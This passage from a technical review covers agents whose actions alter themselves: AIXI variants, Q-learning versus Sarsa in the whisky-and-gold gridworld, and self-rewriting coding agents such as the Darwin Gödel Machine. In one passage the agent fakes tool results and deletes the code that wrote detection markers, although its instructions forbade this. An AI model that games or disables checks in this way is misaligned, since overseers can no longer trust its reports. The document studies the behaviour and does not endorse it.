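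Orseau and Ring illustrate the formula with three environments. "Copycat" stores the agent's actions, "print ones" adds a 1 at every step, and "static" always leaves the same memory. Suppose the agent has two actions, 0 and 1, its memory is 111, and the weights of the steps are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Print ones produces this memory only at step 3, so it contributes 1/8 of its prior weight. Copycat also produces it only at step 3, and for only one of the eight possible action sequences, so it contributes 1/64. Static, with its memory fixed at 111, produces it at every step and contributes its full weight. If static has an eighth of the others' prior weight because its program must contain the three digits, the contributions of copycat, print ones and static are in the ratio 1 to 8 to 8. The agent therefore assigns probability 1/17 to copycat, the only environment of the three in which its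 memory records its actions.

The imbalance gets worse with longer memories. For a random string of 1,000 digits, copycat loses a factor of $2^{1000}$ because only one action sequence produces the string, and static loses about as much because its program has to contain the string. But copycat loses another factor of $2^{1000}$ because these weights penalize late time steps. The agent would be practically certain that its memory had never recorded anything. This distorts its choices less than one might expect, since no action makes any difference in the static world. Orseau and Ring also mention a gentler weighting that would shrink the gap considerably, in which a step counts for more if its number has a short description.

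The formula also gives equal weight to action sequences the agent would choose and ones it never would, so the agent can no longer use what it knows about its own policy, which was the basis of the check for forgeries. The formula is impractical too, since even with two actions there are about $10^{30}$ sequences of 100 steps to consider in every environment. Orseau and Ring suspect that there may be no perfect way to assign such probabilities.

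The absent-minded driver shows how such probabilities can mislead. If she plans to leave at each exit with probability 1/3, she reaches the second exit two thirds as often as the first, so when she arrives at an exit she assigns probability 0.6 to it being the first. Piccione and Rubinstein calculate that with this belief she would prefer to leave with probability 2/3, and they call the conflict with her original plan a paradox. Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, reply that there is no inconsistency. Their reply holds if she treats her behavior at the other exit as fixed by the plan. Leaving now is then worth $0.4\times4=1.6$. Driving on is worth 2 at the first exit and 1 at the second, or $0.6\times2+0.4\times1=1.6$ on average, so she has no reason to depart from her plan. A modification-aware agent would likewise have to separate its current choice from its choices at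 other times when it has the same memory.

### Trusting percepts but not actions

Wyeth's hardened AIXI recalculates its past actions from its stored percepts, so changing only the recorded actions has no effect on it. But it treats the stored percepts as accurate, so false rewards among them would mislead it as they would any other AIXI.

Orseau and Ring's check cannot help this agent either. It compares the recorded actions with the recalculated ones and rejects the record if they differ. Hardened AIXI replaces the recorded actions with the recalculated ones, so the history it uses always matches its policy.

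It could still notice a mismatch if its percepts included camera images of its own movements, but it might misread the cause. In the earlier example, electrodes swapped the robot's arms whenever a red light was on. Suppose there are no electrodes, and an intruder inserts ten false images into the agent's memory in which the light is on and the wrong arm moves. Hardened AIXI would take these as evidence that the light swaps its arms, through the same ability that lets it learn from real tampering. The next time the light came on, it might choose the wrong arm to compensate.

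Hardened AIXI is also deterministic, so in the environment that resets memory it would earn nothing.

Both ways of recalculating actions assume that the agent's code has not changed. Orseau and Ring ask what would happen if the environment could also edit the code, since an agent's earlier self might really have chosen differently. A robot that has just received a better program may find actions in its record that it would no longer take. Although the record is accurate, Orseau and Ring's check would reject it as a forgery, and hardened AIXI would attribute the movements to interference if its camera had recorded them.

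## Experiments with learning programs whose actions change them

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect more reward. Two standard methods of doing this differ from each other much as ignorant and realistic agents do. These programs are simple enough to run, so researchers have let them damage themselves and observed what they learn.

### One update in Q-learning and Sarsa

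Both methods keep a table of numbers $Q(s,a)$, each an estimate of the total reward that follows action $a$ in state $s$. Suppose an action brings a reward $r$ and leads to state $s'$. The program then moves its estimate for that action part of the way towards a target:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Q-learning:}\quad & r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\\
\text{Sarsa:}\quad & r+\gamma\,Q(s',a')
\end{aligned}$$

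Q-learning counts the best action in the next state, whichever action the program goes on to take. In Sarsa, $a'$ is the action that the program really does take next. (The name stands for state, action, reward, state, action.)

Suppose an action gives a robot a reward of 1 but also causes a fault that makes 90% of its later actions random. In the next state the robot chooses between two buttons, with rewards of 10 and 0, and then the task ends. The faulty robot presses the better button with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, so its expected reward in that state is 5.5. Assume there is no discounting, the current estimate of the first action's value is 6, and each update moves the estimate halfway to its target. Q-learning's target is 1 + 10 = 11, so its estimate rises to 8.5. Sarsa's target is also 11 if the robot presses the better button, but if it presses the other, the target is 1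 and the estimate falls to 3.5. If the updates instead shrink in size over time, Q-learning's estimate converges to 11 and Sarsa's to 6.5.

If another route gives no reward at first but leaves the robot intact, that route is worth 10. A robot trained with Q-learning would accept the fault, and one trained with Sarsa would avoid it.

More experience doesn't help Q-learning. Each time the fault makes the robot press the worse button, Q-learning correctly records a reward of 0 for that button and leaves its estimate for the better button at 10. Wyeth's armchair agent makes the same mistake about its own corrupted actions.

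### Whisky and gold

Everitt and colleagues' agents know in advance which policy each action will leave them with. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of small test worlds from DeepMind, including one where an agent has to find this out by acting.

The world is a grid six cells wide and three high. The agent moves one cell at a time and loses 1 point of reward for every step. Reaching a gold coin earns 50 points and ends the episode. On the way there is a flask of whisky, which earns the agent 5 points if it walks over it. Drinking the whisky also raises the agent's exploration rate, the share of its actions that it picks at random, to 0.9. An episode lasts at most 100 steps, and the whisky's effect doesn't carry over to the next one. The agent's input includes whether it has drunk the whisky.

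With four directions available, a drunk agent moves in its intended direction with probability 0.1 + 0.9/4, or about a third of the time. Walking around the flask takes two extra steps, so drinking increases the agent's total reward only if the random moves delay its arrival at the gold by fewer than seven steps.

Leike and colleagues tested Rainbow, a program that replaces the table of estimates with a neural network. They trained one version with the Q-learning update and another with the Sarsa update, for a million steps per run, and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. The Q-learning version learned to drink the whisky and earned less, while the Sarsa version learned to walk round it. Leike and colleagues did not test a third program, A2C, in this experiment because it has no exploration rate for the whisky to change.

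The result depends on how many steps of real rewards Rainbow adds up before it estimates the rest. It normally uses several, and with three it quickly learned to avoid the whisky, because the target then directly includes some of the effects of stumbling. Leike and colleagues used one step so that the program would be a pure case of Q-learning.

They explained the difference by the standard distinction between on-policy and off-policy methods. Sarsa is on-policy, so it learns the value of the policy it is following, while Q-learning is off-policy and learns the value of the best policy "if it could be followed". This explanation turned out to be incomplete.

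### Which methods ignore a modification

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, added one function to the usual model of reinforcement learning:

$$\mathcal{P}_A(a\mid\pi,s)$$

This is the probability that the machine carries out action $a$ in state $s$ when its policy is $\pi$. It can describe a broken actuator or a drunk agent. It can also depend on the whole policy, whereas the function in Wyeth's theorem depends only on the selected action and the history.

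Sarsa can then take two forms, because "the next action" may mean the one the policy would select or the one the machine carries out. Langlois and Everitt call these virtual Sarsa and empirical Sarsa, respectively. They compared both with Q-learning and an evolution strategy, which tries whole policies and keeps those that collect the most reward.

| Method | How it values later steps | Learned to drink the whisky? |
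|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | By the best action | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | By the action the policy would select | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | By the action carried out | No |
| Evolution strategy | By the total reward of the whole policy | No |

Virtual Sarsa is on-policy and still drinks, so the on-policy distinction can't explain which algorithms drink. The equation that Q-learning solves doesn't contain $\mathcal{P}_A$. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning converges to the best policy for a world without the modification if it keeps trying every action in every state. They prove the same for virtual Sarsa if it gradually stops exploring.

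Their whisky test used a smaller grid, four cells by two. Random steps do less harm on a grid that small, so they biased the drunk agent's random steps away from the gold. When a drunk agent chose to go right, it moved right only 19% of the time and left 36% of the time. For each method, every training run produced the same behavior.

Empirical Sarsa accounts for modifications to later actions but not to the current one, as another test shows. Three buttons give rewards of 1, 0 and −1, and the machine tends to press the buttons that the policy makes least likely. If the policy always selects the best button, the machine presses it only 2% of the time, and the average reward is −0.46. Q-learning and both kinds of Sarsa learned this policy because the task has only one step. The evolution strategy learned to select the worst button most often and averaged 0.55.

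Empirical Sarsa may also have no stable policy to converge to. Suppose button 1 gives a reward of 2 and ends the task, button 2 gives a reward of −2 and ends it, and button 3 gives a reward of 1 and allows another press. The machine substitutes button 2 for button 3, but only if the policy always selects 3. With a discount of 0.9, a policy that always selects 1 makes button 3 look better, at 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. Once the policy always selects 3, that button looks worse than button 1, at 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8. A policy that mixes the buttons isn't stable either, because button 3 then looks best again.

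### What goes into the record

In these tests, the program records the action the machine carried out. Langlois and Everitt point out that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa would avoid the whisky if the program recorded the selected action instead. A drunk agent next to the gold would find that selecting "right" often took it somewhere else. It would lower its estimate for that state, and then for drinking. Hardened AIXI gains its advantage over the armchair agent in the same way.

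The remedy works only if the modification depends on the policy's choice in the present state. It might not cover errors from compressing a policy to fit cheaper hardware, since these can depend on the policy's choices in other states.

Q-learning differs greatly from AIXI: it considers no hypotheses about the world, and the main feature they share is taking a maximum over later actions. Langlois and Everitt's theorem is still relevant to the argument about AIXI because it holds for unlimited experience. It provides a clear example of a learner that fails to account for a change in its own behavior however much data it collects, as Bensinger claimed of AIXI. The remedy supports Wyeth's reply that a different record can correct this failure.

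The whisky test is less informative about foresight, because the Sarsa agent avoids the flask only after getting drunk many times, in episodes that always restore it to sobriety. It never has to judge a modification it hasn't yet undergone, which is the case that gives AIXI's defenders the most difficulty.

Both papers are now mainly of historical interest, and later work has moved to agents built on language models. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests such agents in the gridworlds, including whisky and gold. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) also uses whisky and gold, but it describes the flask to the agent as an "item" worth 5 and doesn't mention random actions. The neutral wording matters because a language model that read the word "whisky" might avoid the flask without having learned anything about itself.

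### Programs that test their own rewrites

The evolution strategy did well without a model of what the whisky does. It tried complete policies and compared their rewards. Several recent programs that rewrite their own code use the same principle.

The best-known experiment is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) presented in *Darwin Gödel Machine* as a practical relative of Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. It doesn't have to prove that a rewrite of its code is an improvement. Its designers consider such proofs impossible in practice, since even an extra testing tool may help one coding agent and confuse another.

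The program is a coding agent, which consists of a language model and a scaffold, the surrounding code that gives the model its instructions and tools. The model stays fixed and the agent edits the scaffold. A run starts from one simple agent that can execute commands and overwrite files, and then repeats the following steps:

1. The search picks a parent from an archive of earlier versions, favoring those with high scores and few working offspring.
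2. A separate language model reads the parent's test logs and proposes one improvement.
3. The parent writes the change into a copy of its own code.
4. The new version attempts ten programming tasks, and more if it does well.
5. The new version joins the archive if it can still edit code. Otherwise the search discards it.

After 80 rounds, the best version solved 50.0% of a sample of SWE-bench tasks, which are real bug reports and requests from open-source projects, up from 20.0% for the first version. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements included editing part of a file instead of replacing all of it, and making several attempts at a task before choosing one. They also raised the SWE-bench score of a different language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 19.0% to 59.5%.

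Only 51.3% of the new versions in the SWE-bench run could still edit code. The other rewrites removed this basic ability, and the agent had not foreseen this well enough to prevent it. They did no lasting harm because the parent version remained in the archive. The final score was 23.0% when Zhang and colleagues kept only the latest working version, and 39.0% when they kept the archive but made the original agent write every change.

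The archive also kept versions that scored worse than their parents. Two of them were ancestors of the best agent. A rule that accepted only immediate improvements would have rejected both.

### The successors

The Huxley-Gödel Machine changed how the search chooses a parent. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that a version that scores well may be poor at producing better versions, so this system judges each agent by the results of all its descendants. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that the machine's designers proved that knowing this quantity exactly would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine under certain assumptions. In practice, the system has to estimate it from tests.

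*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that can also edit its improvement procedure, which proposes changes to the program. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, that procedure was fixed and suited only to coding. The new program also learned to predict whether conferences had accepted research papers, raising its accuracy from 0 to 71%, though part of that gain came from learning to answer in the required format. It wrote tools for itself, including a lasting memory and a record of how its versions had performed, which recalls Hibbard's self-modelling agent. The improvement procedures also carried over to a new task, grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. The main experiments still kept the language models, the tests and the method for choosing which versions to modify fixed, and the paper doesn't claim to show self-accelerating improvement.

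*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives the agent better evidence for each edit. The agent can compare its own attempts at two tasks, or compare its attempt at one task with an attempt by an agent from another lineage. The table shows what each system achieved by rewriting code around a fixed language model.

| System | Benchmark | First version | Best version |
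|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | SWE-bench sample | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Hyperagents | Polyglot | 8.4% | 26.7% |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | Polyglot | 50.8% | 93.3% |

The final scores don't show which search method works best, because the Mendel system started with a much stronger language model. Mendel's best scaffold reached 96.9% with another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

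### What a test can miss

Testing a rewrite captures any effect it has on the score, even if no one understands the cause, so a program can find good upgrades without a model of itself. But the bad upgrades have to be reversible. The Darwin Gödel Machine runs in an isolated environment, and an outside program that it cannot edit keeps the earlier versions. A robot deciding whether to walk through a furnace room has no earlier version to return to if the heat damages it. Testing is also expensive. One SWE-bench run takes about two weeks and costs about \$22,000.

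The test must also measure what its designers care about. Zhang and colleagues tried to stop their agent's language model from writing out the results of a tool that it had never run. They added special markers to the log whenever a tool ran, so markers in the model's own text would show that it was faking. One version of the agent faked less and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another scored 2 by deleting the code that wrote the markers, although its instructions said to leave them alone. It still faked tool results, but the test could no longer detect this. Such tricks were more common when the agent could read the checking code.

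Self-prediction would not have prevented this, because an agent that foresaw the effect of deleting the markers and cared only about its score would have deleted them deliberately.

A benchmark also leaves out most of the situations that a program may later face. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) cautions that benchmark gains do not by themselves establish safety or improvement on other tasks. An afternoon of programming exercises also won't reveal that a rewrite makes the agent fail after a month of continuous use.

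### Predicting the effect of an edit

These searches do involve some prediction, because the language model that proposes a change presumably expects it to help. But the Huxley-Gödel Machine's rule for choosing parents takes no account of what an edit says. If a version and its descendants have solved $n_s$ tasks and failed $n_f$, the rule gives it an average rating of

$$\frac{1+n_s}{2+n_s+n_f}$$

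A version with 30 successes and 18 failures gets a value of 0.62. An untested version gets 1/2, whether its edit fixes a serious bug or deletes the main program.

In *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, Darzi, Balija and He (2026) tried to do better by scoring edits before running them. Their scoring formula combines the parent's success rate with eight numbers computed from the text of the edit. They fitted it to 96 edits whose results they had measured, then used it to pick one of eight proposed edits at each step.

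The forecasts were useful even though the predicted rankings correlated only weakly with the measured ones (0.18 to 0.34, where 1 would be perfect). With GPT-4o on HumanEval+, a set of short programming problems, the search found an agent that solved 87.0% of new problems. A formula that used only the parent's success rate led to an agent that solved 84.2%, and the Huxley-Gödel rule, with the same testing budget, to one that solved 85.1%. The lead over the Huxley-Gödel rule could be due to chance. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the same problems, the forecasts led to 86.6% and the Huxley-Gödel rule to 86.5%.

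Darzi and colleagues fitted their formula outside the agent, so their result shows only that the text of an edit contains some information about the edit's effect. It does not show whether the agent could have made the forecast itself.

A limited search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment in which researchers asked a system how it would behave after a change to its code or weights, made the change, and checked the answer. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trains language models to predict how edits to a prompt will alter their answers, and the models improve considerably. But these edits change only the model's input. In 2006, Bongard, Zykov and Lipson came closer in one way, by showing that a robot could keep inferring the shape of its own body and use this model to recover after damage. The robot's model covered its limbs but not the program that controlled them.

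*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports a complication that any direct experiment would face. Language models trained to predict one of their own tendencies became much better at it, but the training also shifted the tendency. A model's predictions could therefore match its training data and still be wrong about its current behavior. The paper recommends measuring the behavior again after training and comparing the predictions with the new measurement. It also found that a model's reports about itself can become more accurate just because training has made it more like other models, in which case forecasts made without consulting the model improve too.

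A direct test would be fairly easy to add to the Darwin Gödel Machine or its successors. Before anyone ran a new version, the agent would read the proposed edit to its scaffold and predict which tasks the new version would start or stop solving. Researchers could compare these predictions with the results, and with the predictions of a different language model that had read the same edit. If the two models did equally well, the agent would be relying on general knowledge about coding agents. That would still count as success by Bensinger's standard, under which an agent can learn about itself from others of its kind. The test would not settle the dispute about AIXI, because in these searches an outside program could use the agent's predictions to choose the next edit, whereas AIXI's own formula takes a maximum at every later step.
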